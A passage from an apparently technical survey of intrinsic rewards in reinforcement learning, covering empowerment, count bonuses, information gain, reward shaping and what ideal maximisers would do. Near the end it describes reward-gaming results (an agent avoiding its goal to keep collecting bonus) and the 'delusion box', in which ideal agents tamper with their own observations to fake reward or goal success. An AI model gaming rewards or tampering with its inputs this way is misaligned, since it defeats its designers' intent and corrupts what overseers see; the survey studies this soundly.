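Now suppose the agent has a lamp with a two-way switch. If the switch always works, the agent can choose between two outcomes and has 1 bit of empowerment. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, the capacity is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

The agent can still turn the lamp on or off, but a failure rate of one in ten reduces its empowerment by almost half. At a failure rate of one in two, its empowerment is zero, because the lamp behaves the same way whatever the agent does. At ten in ten, its empowerment is back to 1 bit, because the agent can set the switch to the opposite of what it wants.

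Empowerment therefore differs from a count of possible futures. A roulette wheel has dozens of outcomes, but the player has no empowerment over where the ball lands. Death reduces empowerment to zero, and Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling a predator by assuming that, once it has eaten the agent, all actions have the same effect.

### Computing the capacity

When outcomes are random, there is usually no simple formula for the best mix of action sequences. For small problems, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves the mix in rounds:

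1. It calculates how often each outcome would occur under the current mix.
2. For each action sequence, it measures how far that sequence's own outcomes differ from this average, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence D in bits.
3. It multiplies the probability of the sequence by 2ᴰ, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose one button lights a red lamp, another lights a green lamp, and a third lights one of the two at random. If the agent starts by pressing each button a third of the time, D is 1 for the first two buttons and 0 for the third, because the third button's outcomes match the average. The new probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and after another round they are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. The mutual information rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80 and then 0.89, approaching the capacity of 1 bit as the probability of pressing the third button falls toward 0.

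Empowerment is impractical to calculate this way for long action sequences. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) adds that each state is a separate optimisation problem, so the calculation can't reuse results from neighbouring states the way ordinary value calculations do.

When movement is continuous, a perfect sensor could distinguish infinitely many positions, so the capacity would be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor to keep the capacity finite and treats the effect of the controls as linear. The standard water-filling method then divides limited effort among the directions of motion, favouring those in which the controls have the most effect.

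### Training a decoder

For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to estimate the mutual information. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, credit Mohamed and Rezende with first using this approach for intrinsic control in 2015. It relies on a bound that Barber and Agakov published in 2003. The network, called a decoder and written q, guesses the actions from the outcome. For any decoder,

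I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(A | S′)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the actions before the outcome is known. The second term is zero if the decoder is always certain and right, and becomes more negative as its guesses get worse. Training improves the decoder, which tightens the bound, and adjusts the choice of actions, which raises the mutual information. This is called variational empowerment. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) give the gap between the bound and the mutual information, for a given way of choosing actions, as the average divergence between the true probabilities of the actions given the outcome and the decoder's probabilities.

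With the faulty switch, the bound depends on how confident the decoder is that the lamp matches the switch. At 90%, which is the correct confidence, the bound equals the true figure of 0.53 bits. At 99%, it drops to 0.32 bits, and at 50%, it is zero. A state may therefore appear to offer little control only because the decoder hasn't yet learned to interpret what happens there.

### Skill discovery

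*Variational Intrinsic Control*, by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), applies the same bound to a different kind of message, a skill, which is a way of behaving that can react to events. The agent picks a skill, and the decoder uses the agent's final state to predict which one.

*Diversity Is All You Need*, by Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), uses a fixed set of skills. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill z at random and gives it to the policy as an extra input. A classifier q then guesses z from each state the agent visits, and the agent's reward is

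r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

With eight equally likely skills, the agent receives a reward of 0 in a state that doesn't help the classifier identify the skill, and 3 bits in a state that identifies it with certainty. The skills spread into different parts of the environment because overlap would make them harder to identify. The full objective also rewards randomness in the actions, given the state and the skill.

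*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it "potential empowerment", because it is the most control an agent could have from a given state. Skill discovery instead maximises "effective empowerment", the information that the agent's current skills actually carry into its future. The paper gives the example of a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment climbs to the top, where it has the most routes to choose from, and stays there. An agent rewarded for effective empowerment learns to go down by a different route for each skill.

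The two are equal if the agent has the best possible set of skills for its starting state, so a well-trained set of skills can be used to estimate how empowering that state is. But skill-discovery methods generally assume a fixed starting state and don't teach the agent to look for a better one. Ji and colleagues knew of no method that maximised potential empowerment at scale in complex continuous environments. Most large experiments in this area are therefore only weak evidence about whether an agent rewarded for empowerment would seek out states with many options and stay in them.

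The behaviour is clearer in small grids, where empowerment can be calculated exactly. One grid has a hallway with a key at the top, and some areas are closed to an agent without the key. Under the policy that maximises potential empowerment, the agent fetches the key and takes it to the middle of the room, from which it can reach the most distinguishable places. However, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent may stay in a fairly small area if it can switch between many states there.

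### Choosing the horizon

The designer has to choose n, the number of steps, and the choice can change which states score highest. The scores below are for an agent that can identify every room in the twelve-room maze.

| Starting room | 1 step (bits) | 5 steps (bits) | 10 steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, next to the pit | 1.58 | 2.81 | 3.58 |
| Room 6, the middle | 1.58 | 3.46 | 3.58 |
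| Room 11, the exit | 1.00 | 2.58 | 3.46 |
| The pit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a horizon of one step, room 1 scores as high as the middle of the passage, because falling into the pit counts as an option like any other. With five steps, the middle scores clearly higher. With ten, the agent can get almost anywhere from almost anywhere, so the rooms on the passage score almost the same, though all still score far higher than the pit.

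Ji and colleagues replaced the fixed horizon with a random stopping time that depends on the discount γ. They calculated empowerment in a grid divided in two by a wall with a narrow door. With γ = 0.5, which means looking one step ahead on average, the door and the centre of each half scored highly. With γ = 0.95, or 19 steps on average, the highest scores were around the door, where an agent can quickly reach either half.

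### Choosing the sensors

An outcome adds to empowerment only if the agent can distinguish it from others. Klyubin and colleagues tested this by putting either a fixed box or one the agent could push in their open grid, then calculating five-step empowerment in the cells around it.

| What the sensor reports | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's position | 5.86–5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |
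| The positions of the agent and the box | 5.86–5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93–7.79 bits, higher near the box |

A fixed box restricts the agent's movement whether or not the agent can see it. A pushable box gives the agent something more to control, but this affects its empowerment only if the sensor detects where the box is. By choosing what the sensor detects, the designer therefore decides what the agent will try to influence.

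The same applies to the maze if rooms 4 and 7 are both grey. From room 5 the agent can reach five rooms in two presses but see only four colours, so its empowerment is 2 bits measured over observations and 2.32 bits measured over states. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives the general condition for deterministic environments: the two values are equal only if the agent's observations distinguish all the final states that the best choice of actions would use.

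An agent can also gain empowerment by changing its body. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design an agent's set of moves, with a small penalty for each move added. The agent's sensor gave a rough direction to a signal source, with 16 possible readings. Near the source, four moves were enough to produce any of the 16 readings after four steps, so empowerment reached its maximum of 4 bits. Twenty cells away, the agent couldn't get to the other side of the source in time, so its empowerment was 2.81 bits and the algorithm kept two or three moves.

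### Acting blind or reacting

In the original definition, the agent commits to all n actions in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. Suppose a coin flip decides whether "up" turns a lamp on or off, and the final sensor reading shows only the lamp. If the agent has to choose a switch position before seeing the coin, the lamp will be on half the time either way, so its empowerment is zero. But if it can choose after seeing the coin, it can set the lamp however it likes, which is 1 bit of control.

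Capdepuy proposed a version in 2011 that allows such reactions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, build on it. It replaces mutual information with directed information, which adds up, step by step, what the actions so far reveal about the next observation beyond what earlier observations already revealed:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

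This separates the agent's influence on its observations from the observations' influence on the agent. It also counts everything the agent observes along the way. In the open grid, all 25 two-step sequences produce different paths, so the score rises from 3.70 bits to 4.64. In the corner, they produce 11 different paths, so the score rises from 2.58 bits to 3.46.

Abel and colleagues use the same measure in the other direction to define plasticity, which is how much an agent's observations influence its actions. An agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. They prove that an agent's plasticity and the empowerment it actually exercises, measured over the same period, can't add up to more than the maximum information that its actions or its observations could carry in that period, whichever is smaller.

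They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The lever never works in the leftmost room, works more often in each room to the right, and always works in the rightmost room. When the lever doesn't work, the light changes at random. The mouse can learn the most about how the light behaves by itself at the left end, and it has the most control over the light at the right end. A reward for surprise would probably draw the mouse to the left, while a reward for empowerment would draw it to the right. But the limit applies only within a single period, so an agent can alternate between learning and control.

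### Whether the options are any use

Empowerment counts all distinguishable outcomes equally, including ones nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a robot and a person who has one of four possible goals. The robot can let the person reach any of the four, or it can block them all and give the person a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. Over three steps, counting whole paths, the person's empowerment is 3.70 bits when the goals are reachable and 9 bits when the robot blocks them and provides the switches.

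They also generated 50,000 random one-step situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no control could be wasted in this way. Even then, empowerment only partly matched a score based on the person's chances of reaching each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Ji and colleagues proved that empowerment has some general usefulness in environments with finitely many states. If an agent learns a set of skills and then receives a random reward function that favours no state in advance, the reward it can expect from its best skill is at least a fixed multiple of the information its skills carry. This guarantees a minimum expected reward, but a state with higher empowerment can still offer less reward than one with lower empowerment. For example, suppose an agent can reliably reach either of two rooms from one state. From another state,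 it can aim for any of three rooms, reaching the one it wants 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The first state has more empowerment, at 1 bit compared with 0.66. But if the reward in each room is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the agent sees the rewards before choosing, its expected reward is 0.56 from the first state and 0.59 from the second.

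In continuous environments, high empowerment does not guarantee even a minimum effect on reward. An agent might have a huge number of distinguishable skills that all end within a millimetre of one another. Its empowerment can then be arbitrarily large, even though any reward that varies smoothly with position is almost the same whichever skill the agent picks.

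## In what sense do these rewards depend on the agent's history?

A program with a complete map of the maze can compute a room's empowerment before the agent acts, but it can't compute a count bonus without knowing where the agent has been. "History" can mean several different records, though, and the rewards differ in which ones they depend on.

### What each reward needs as input

Some programs keep a record of each episode and erase it when the next begins. For example, an agent might receive a reward of 1 the first time it enters each room in an episode and 0 when it returns. The reward for stepping from room 5 into room 6 then depends on whether the agent has already entered room 6 in that episode. Such a reward is non-Markovian, because the current state and action do not determine it.

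Other programs never wipe the record. A count bonus over the whole of training shrinks each time the agent enters room 6, even if the entries are in different episodes. This reward is also non-stationary, meaning its value for the same state and action changes during training.

Rewards based on prediction error, random network distillation (RND) and learning progress depend on the weights of a network that is still learning. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* computes its rewards from a model of the environment that learns alongside the policy. The weights are a compressed record of the agent's experience, but chance also affects them. In VIME, Houthooft and colleagues trained the model on random samples from a pool of recent steps, so two runs with identical actions and observations could produce different rewards.

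Empowerment depends only on the current state and the dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state. The past matters only if it has affected the current state, as when the agent now carries a key. But if the program has to learn the dynamics or train a decoder, its estimate of empowerment also depends on history. As the decoder learns, its estimate for the faulty lamp rises even though the lamp hasn't changed. This dependence disappears if the estimate becomes accurate, whereas a count bonus depends on the counts however long training lasts.

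### The order of visits drops out of the total

A reward can depend on the agent's history at every step even when the total reward does not depend on most of that history. Suppose all visit counts start at zero and two agents leave room 1, each making five presses. The bonus is 1/√N, where N is the visit count, including the current visit.

| Rooms entered | Bonuses | Total | Total with γ = 0.9 |
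|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 0.707, 0.707, 1 | 4.414 | 3.644 |
| 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0.707, 0.707 | 4.414 | 3.689 |

Each room pays 1 for its first visit and 0.707 for its second, whenever those visits happen. If N(s) is the final count for room s, the undiscounted total is

total = Σ over s of (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N(s))

This formula leaves out the order of the visits, so the goal depends only on the visit counts. Discounting makes the order matter a little, and here it favours the agent that reaches room 4 two presses sooner.

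Information gain has a similar property. Let Hₜ be the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works after t steps, measured as entropy. The expected gain from a step is the expected fall in this uncertainty, and the intermediate terms cancel when we add the steps up:

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

The expected total therefore depends only on how uncertain the agent is at the start and how uncertain it can expect to be at the end.

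*Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) points out that this holds for averages but not for individual runs. A coin that could have any bias shows the difference after two flips. The table gives all amounts in bits.

| Two flips | Probability | Sum of the two information gains | Fall in uncertainty from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side twice | 2/3 | 0.383 | 0.623 |
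| One of each | 1/3 | 0.661 | 0.180 |
| Average | | 0.476 | 0.476 |

If the flips differ, the second moves the agent's beliefs back towards where they began. This still counts as a gain, because the divergence between old and new beliefs is never negative. An agent rewarded after each flip therefore receives more reward from contradictory evidence than from consistent evidence, although it ends up knowing less. Rewarding each flip gives the same total on average as rewarding the agent once after both flips only if outcomes occur as often as the agent's beliefs imply.

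Sun and colleagues defined the value of an action on whole histories, as the expected gain from the action plus the expected value of the longer history that results. In a small environment where the agent observes the state, the program can replace the history with a much shorter record of how often each action in each state has led to each next state, because these counts and the initial beliefs determine the agent's current beliefs.

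### Why seeing the current state is not enough

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to tour both. When it returns from the first room, it is in the same state as at the start. If its policy depends only on the state and always picks left, it tours the left room twice. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it sees both rooms in half of its episodes. An agent that remembers where it has been can see both every time.

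A clock would also work on this map, since the agent could go left at the start and right halfway through. But if its moves sometimes fail, the agent can no longer tell from the time which room it has visited.

Mutti and colleagues proved that, when the goal is to spread visits evenly within one episode, some policy that uses the history and never randomises is always optimal. A policy that sees only the current state does worse whenever its best option is to randomise. Memory brings no advantage when the goal concerns the average over infinitely many episodes, because an agent without memory can produce any average pattern of visits that an agent with memory can. The coin-tossing agent, for example, spends equal time in the two rooms in the long run.

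When the counts run over the whole of training, the updates to the policy act as a kind of memory. As the bonus for room 6 shrinks, training makes the agent less likely to go there. But the updates lag behind the bonus. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, explain that learning from a moving target takes more data, and that old bonuses persist in the value estimates after the actual bonuses have shrunk. The agent may then explore too much or go back and forth between neighbouring states. Their method learns one value for the task and another for exploration, and adds them only when the agent chooses an action:

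score of an action = task value + κ × exploration value

Setting κ to zero stops the exploration immediately. The exploration value still has to follow a changing reward, though.

### Adding the counts to the state

A more direct fix is to show the agent the record that determines its reward. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, call this approach SOFE. For a count bonus, the policy receives the table of counts with its usual observation. The reward is then a fixed function of this enlarged state. The table also changes predictably, because entering a room adds one to that room's count and leaves the others unchanged. If nothing else is hidden from the agent, the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process.

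They tested this first in mazes of 32 by 32 cells with no task reward. Agents that saw the counts generally covered more of the maze than agents trained on the same bonus without seeing them. In a maze with a goal 75 correct actions away, agents without any bonus never reached the goal during training. Three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible score, but only when the agent saw the counts. One of the three used a network with its own memory, which could in principle have learned to track the counts without being given them.

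The results were less consistent in DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and must move right every time to reach the goal. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared SOFE with DeRL, an earlier method that trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. The table shows the average scores when both used the learning algorithm DQN, with 0.99 being a perfect score.

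| Width of the grid | DeRL | SOFE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

SOFE did better than DeRL on the three largest grids, although its scores varied a lot. With another algorithm, PPO, SOFE scored only 0.07 on the grid of width 24, against 0.63 for DeRL. Since the two methods also differ in other ways, this test doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the counts.

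For camera images, the SOFE experiments used a bonus called E3B, which measures novelty by comparing a compressed description of the new image with a matrix that summarises the earlier ones. SOFE gives the policy that matrix as an extra input. In Procgen-Maze, which has a new layout and new graphics in every episode, the agents reached the goal consistently only with this input. In MiniHack, a game of connected rooms, E3B solved the task without it.

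Creus Castanyer and colleagues also gave trained agents a false table of visit counts, in which every cell but one was marked as visited. The agents headed efficiently for the remaining cell, following the recorded counts rather than their actual history.

### Does this make the goal state-based?

Mutti and colleagues formally turn a history-dependent goal into a reward on states in an ordinary decision process. They replace each state with the entire history that led to it and give a single reward at the end of the episode, based on how evenly that history covers the environment. Any other ranking of histories could be rewritten in the same way, so we can't learn anything about a goal from the fact that it is state-based after the rewriting.

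These rewards differ in how much of the past the state has to contain. The twelve-room maze has 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible sequences of ten rooms, ignoring which rooms have doors between them. An undiscounted count bonus needs the number of visits to each room, and there are 352,716 ways to distribute ten visits among twelve rooms. A first-visit bonus needs only a record of which rooms have been visited, which has 4,096 possible values. Some goals need even less. In a three-state version of the two-room map, Mutti and colleagues found that an agent can behave optimally if it remembers its last two states. In another three-state environment, called River Swim, any memory shorter than the full ten-step episode led to some loss. They also proved that finding the best history-based policy is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

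Whether an agent can tamper with the record of its visits depends on where the record is kept. Chalk marks in the rooms of a maze are part of the maze, so an agent rewarded for entering unmarked rooms could get more reward by erasing the marks. If the training program keeps the counts instead and the agent has no access to them, it can change them only by visiting rooms.

For arguments about instrumental convergence, the useful test is whether the goal can reward two agents differently when they are in the same physical situation but have different pasts. A count bonus can, whether or not the policy receives the counts as input. Adding the counts to the state also changes which states the agent can reach, because every press in the pit then leads to a new state even though nothing around the agent changes. Comparing the agent's options in and out of the pit can therefore give different results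 depending on whether the states include the counts.

### Knowledge as part of the state

The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, an idea from 1959, makes the agent's knowledge part of the state. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses it to analyse intrinsic rewards. Each state in their framework combines the physical state s with the full history h, which contains everything the agent could have learned. Caron and colleagues pair the physical state with the agent's current beliefs instead, so histories that lead to the same beliefs count as the same. In both versions, an entire learning algorithm is a single policy that chooses actions based on what the agent knows, and those actions change what the agent will know later.

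Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal gives a reward of 21. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush gives 150 per meal, and otherwise it gives nothing. Moving between the plants gives a reward of -5, and the discount factor is 0.95. Eating on the weed forever is worth 420, while going to the bush, tasting it and returning if it has no food is worth 600. An algorithm that doesn't account for its future learning compares only fixed plans, such as staying at the bush even if it has no food. It values that plan at only 280, so it never leaves the weed.

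They split the value of a state into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

Here V is the value under the best possible learning algorithm, and h₀ is the history before the agent has learned anything. The bracketed term is the value of information, or how much the agent's knowledge changes the reward it can expect from s. The last term is the value of opportunity, or how good it is to be in s without that knowledge.

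At the weed, the value of opportunity is 600. If the caterpillar already knew that the bush was rich, its position would be worth 2,845, so the value of that information is 2,245. If it knew that the bush had no food, its position would be worth 420, so the value of that information is −180. Bad news has negative value under this definition, but knowing in advance which is true is worth 62.5 on average.

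Lidayan and colleagues describe counts, prediction error and information gain as signals of the value of information, though none of them measures it directly. A television with endless new channels, for example, keeps producing novelty, but what it shows may never help the agent earn task reward. An information-gain bonus also fades quickly, which hurts the agent even when all the information is relevant. *What Information Buys in Active Inference (2026)* shows that, if the task reward is fixed and the weight on information doesn't grow with the number of episodes, the agent has a constant chance of abandoning the best action. When the task reward can change, properly scaled information gain does have an advantage.

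They place empowerment in both categories. One part of its formula rewards variety in the agent's actions, which they treat as a signal of the value of information. The other part lowers the score of states where actions stop having predictable effects, and this indicates a low value of opportunity. The first interpretation fits poorly when the agent already knows the dynamics, because it then learns nothing from trying different actions.

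### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

A designer who uses a bonus only to speed up learning doesn't want it to change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to achieve this with a potential φ, a number that says how desirable each physical state is. Lidayan and colleagues extended the method to potentials that depend on the whole history. The bonus for going from history h to the longer history h′ is

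F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

Suppose φ is 0 until the agent finds out where the exit is and 10 from then on, with γ = 0.9. The discovery earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Every later step gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the discounted sum of these penalties is −9. The agent gets the bonus early, when it can guide learning, and the later penalties cancel it completely.

In general, the potentials cancel and leave a total of −φ(h₀), which the agent's behaviour can't affect. By the theorem, any bonus of this form leaves the optimal learning algorithms unchanged, and for any other bonus there is some environment in which a suboptimal algorithm scores best once the bonus is added.

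Lidayan and colleagues note that information gain has the required form when γ = 1 and φ is minus the uncertainty. Its expected total, as shown earlier, is H₀ − H_T, which depends on what the agent does. Discounting over an unlimited future shrinks the last potential to zero, but without discounting it remains in the total. An undiscounted information-gain bonus over a fixed lifetime therefore still favours an agent that finishes with more knowledge, unless the designer sets the final potential to zero.

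They did set it to zero in an experiment with a two-armed bandit, a game in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One lever pays out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and the agent has ten pulls to find out which is which. The researchers trained a network with memory on many such games, so that it became a learning algorithm for new ones. Without a bonus, early versions of the network switched levers too often, so the researchers chose a potential equal to the number of times the agent had pulled the lever that paid out first. With this bonus, the network learned faster and still arrived at the best strategy. When they used the same number directly as a reward, the network learned to stick with the first lever that paid out, even if it was the poor one. If the poor lever pays out on the first pull, sticking with it for the remaining nine brings 0.9 payouts on average, compared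 with 8.1 from the good lever.

Ordinary reinforcement learning usually looks for a policy that depends only on the physical state, so Lidayan and colleagues proved a second theorem for that case. If the potential never falls during training and has an upper limit, at some point it can hardly rise any further. From then on, a policy that maximises the combined reward is also nearly optimal for the task. The proof assumes episodes of equal length. In a finite environment, the number of different states the agent has visited is a suitable potential. Lidayan and colleagues also list count-based rewards among those that fit the theorem naturally, but the running total of 1/√N bonuses is unsuitable because it has no upper limit.

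They tested this in Mountain Car, with a cost of 1 for each step and at most 200 steps in an episode. The researchers compared three bonuses based on the car's distance from the bottom, with ten runs each:

| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance, paid directly | The car went farther at first, then learned to avoid the goal and collect more bonus |
| Current distance as a potential | No harm to the final policy, but no help in learning |
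| Greatest distance so far in training as a potential | The car learned to reach the goal sooner, without avoiding it later |

The second bonus probably didn't help because the car has to roll back to build up speed, and it lost the bonus each time it did. Whether the first bonus causes harm depends on its weight.

Prediction-error curiosity doesn't satisfy the second theorem as it stands, because the error can rise and fall. Lidayan and colleagues converted it in a corridor of eight states with a noisy television near the start and a reward at the far end. With a large enough weight on the unconverted bonus, the agent reliably ended up watching the television. The converted bonus used two potentials, one for how unfamiliar a state was and one for the model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of steps. The agent found the reward sooner with this bonus than with no bonus, and kept collecting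 it. The researchers chose the unfamiliarity values by hand, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how well the conversion would work in a large environment.

### The goal domain of each reward

A reward's goal domain depends on whether the agent's actions can change the reward even when the observations are the same. A count of rooms is the same no matter which wall the agent presses against, but a model that predicts the effects of actions learns something different from each press. A reward based on such a model therefore ranks action-observation histories, although the actions affect it only through what they teach the model. The table assumes that the agent can tell states apart, and it leaves out random effects on network weights.

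| Reward | What the program needs besides the latest step | Goal domain |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus within an episode | Visits so far in this episode | Observation histories of one episode |
| Count or pseudo-count bonus over training | All visits so far, or a density model trained on them | Observation histories over the whole of training |
| Count bonus for each action in each state | How often the agent has tried each action in each state | Action-observation histories |
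| RND | The predictor's current weights | Observation histories over the whole of training |
| Prediction error | The model's current weights | Action-observation histories over the whole of training |
| Learning progress | The model before and after learning | Action-observation histories over the whole of training |
| Information gain about the dynamics | The agent's beliefs before and after the step | Action-observation histories over the whole of training |
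| Empowerment with known dynamics | The dynamics | States |
| Empowerment with a learned model or decoder | The current weights | Action-observation histories, or states once the estimate is accurate |

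## What would a perfect maximiser of each reward do?

Many of the failures described so far come from imperfect learning. Value estimates lag behind a changing bonus, a decoder misidentifies an outcome, or a model memorises static. An ideal agent has none of these problems. It may start out without knowing how its environment works, but it draws the right conclusions from everything it observes and always chooses the actions with the highest expected return. Its behaviour depends only on the reward, its starting beliefs and what the environment allows.

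### An alarm and a colourful display

Viteri and colleagues compare ideal agents by adding an alarm to the display described earlier, where the agent sets the digit and the colour is random. The alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action permanently puts the machine into one of two modes. If the agent inspects, the first digit reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes dark. If it plays, the first digit is random, but the display stays on and the agent can set the digit from then on. In both modes, the agent's readings alternate between the display and the alarm, so it always notices if the alarm rings.

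The agent knows all this in advance, but not whether or when the alarm will ring. It gives "never" a probability of 1/2, the first alarm reading 1/4, the second 1/8, and so on.

An agent that wants to learn should inspect. Viteri and colleagues make this precise by asking whether one agent could use its own records to fake another's. An agent that inspected can fake a player's records, because it has the same alarm readings and can make up the display with coin flips. But a player can't fake the inspection result, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. No method of guessing is right more than half the time in both possible cases, when a late alarm is coming and when none is.

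The table gives the return from each choice.

| What the agent maximises | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus over 100 steps | at most 20.4 | about 30 |
| Surprise, γ = 0.9 (bits) | 2.68 | 8.01 |
| Empowerment, long-run average (bits per step) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Information gain, γ = 0.9 (bits) | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| Information gain, no discount (bits) | 2 | 2 |

The count bonus here is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen the current reading. After an inspection, the dark display and the silent alarm both give the reading 0, so the agent sees almost nothing else and its bonus shrinks. An agent that plays spreads its observations over several readings, and the bonus for each one shrinks separately. Viteri and colleagues prove that every best policy plays if the agent adds up its bonuses over 64 steps or more. Over an unlimited future, the total bonus is infinite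 and the average is zero whatever the agent does, so the count bonus no longer favours either choice.

An agent that maximises surprise does better by playing and staying ignorant than by inspecting, however patient it is. The first reading gives 2 bits of surprise either way, but after that a player gets another bit from the random colour every time it reads the display. A player also expects more surprise from the first alarm reading, 0.81 bits compared with 0.5 for an agent that inspected, because inspecting has already removed some of the uncertainty.

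An agent that maximises empowerment plays because it can set the digit only while the display is on. Knowing about an alarm it can't influence adds nothing to its control. The result is the same however many steps the agent looks ahead, as long as the formula counts only the final reading.

With a discount or a deadline, an ideal agent rewarded for information gain prefers to inspect, because inspecting yields 1 bit immediately. Without either, it has no reason to prefer inspecting, even though that is the choice that answers the question. Both choices bring 2 bits in total on average, since the agent's uncertainty about a late alarm shrinks towards zero if it waits forever.

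Viteri and colleagues designed this machine to make several rewards fail, so it doesn't show how often they fail elsewhere. They also prove that if the agent considers only finitely many possible worlds and gives each a nonzero probability, a policy that explores strictly better by their definition always has higher undiscounted information gain. The alarm falls outside this result because it could ring at infinitely many different times.

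Three other objectives were tested in separate small examples, where one action reveals an unknown bit and the others reveal nothing. Each policy was judged by its score in the less favourable of the two possible worlds. An agent that spreads its time as evenly as possible over states never takes the revealing action. An agent that maximises the unpredictability of its actions and their outcomes takes it a third of the time, and one trained with the skill-discovery method from *Diversity Is All You Need* takes it at most half the time.

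Viteri and colleagues construct a score that avoids all these mistakes, but no program can compute it for every environment. The score is a weighted sum of the errors an agent would make in faking the records of other policies.

### Three bits in stages or four at once

Information gain is one of several ways to measure how much an agent's beliefs have changed, and the choice of measure can reverse what an ideal agent does. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, the world has four unknown bits, so there are sixteen equally likely possibilities. The agent can either learn all four bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth.

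Let q be the probability of a possibility before an observation and p its probability afterwards. Each reward in the table adds up some measure of the change from q to p over all sixteen possibilities. Returns are undiscounted.

| Reward for each change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, p log₂(p/q) | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change, (p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
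| Hellinger, (√p − √q)² | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change, \|p − q\| | 1.88 | 3 |

The absolute change in probability is the easiest measure to follow. When the agent learns the first bit, eight possibilities double from 1/16 to 1/8 and the other eight drop to zero, so the changes add up to 1. The second and third bits each add another 1, because each doubles the probability of half the remaining possibilities and eliminates the rest. If the agent learns everything in one step, the true possibility rises by 15/16 and the others lose 15/16 between them, for a total of about 1.88. The measure can never exceed 2 for a single observation, so learning in several small steps can give more total reward than learning the same thing at once.

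Information gain favours the four bits because its expected total depends only on how much uncertainty the agent removes. The squared change adds up in a similar way.

The Hellinger and absolute rewards come from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013). They do have some merit. On the alarm machine, both favour inspecting even without a discount, whereas information gain then gives the agent no preference. For the four bits, both rewards still favour the stages when γ is 0.9 or above, but an agent with a much lower γ would take all four bits at once.

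### Agents that seek only knowledge

The paper by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter belongs to a line of work on agents whose only goal is to learn. This work starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* replaced the external reward with knowledge, so the agent needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world completely.

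In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask what four such ideal agents would do if they could tamper with their own senses. They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. At every step, the agent sends the box a program, which the box uses to turn the real observation into the one the agent receives. The agent can leave its observations unchanged or replace them with any others.

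| Agent | Utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once | Shows itself the goal being met |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correct prediction | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) at a fixed distance in the future | Does not use it constantly |

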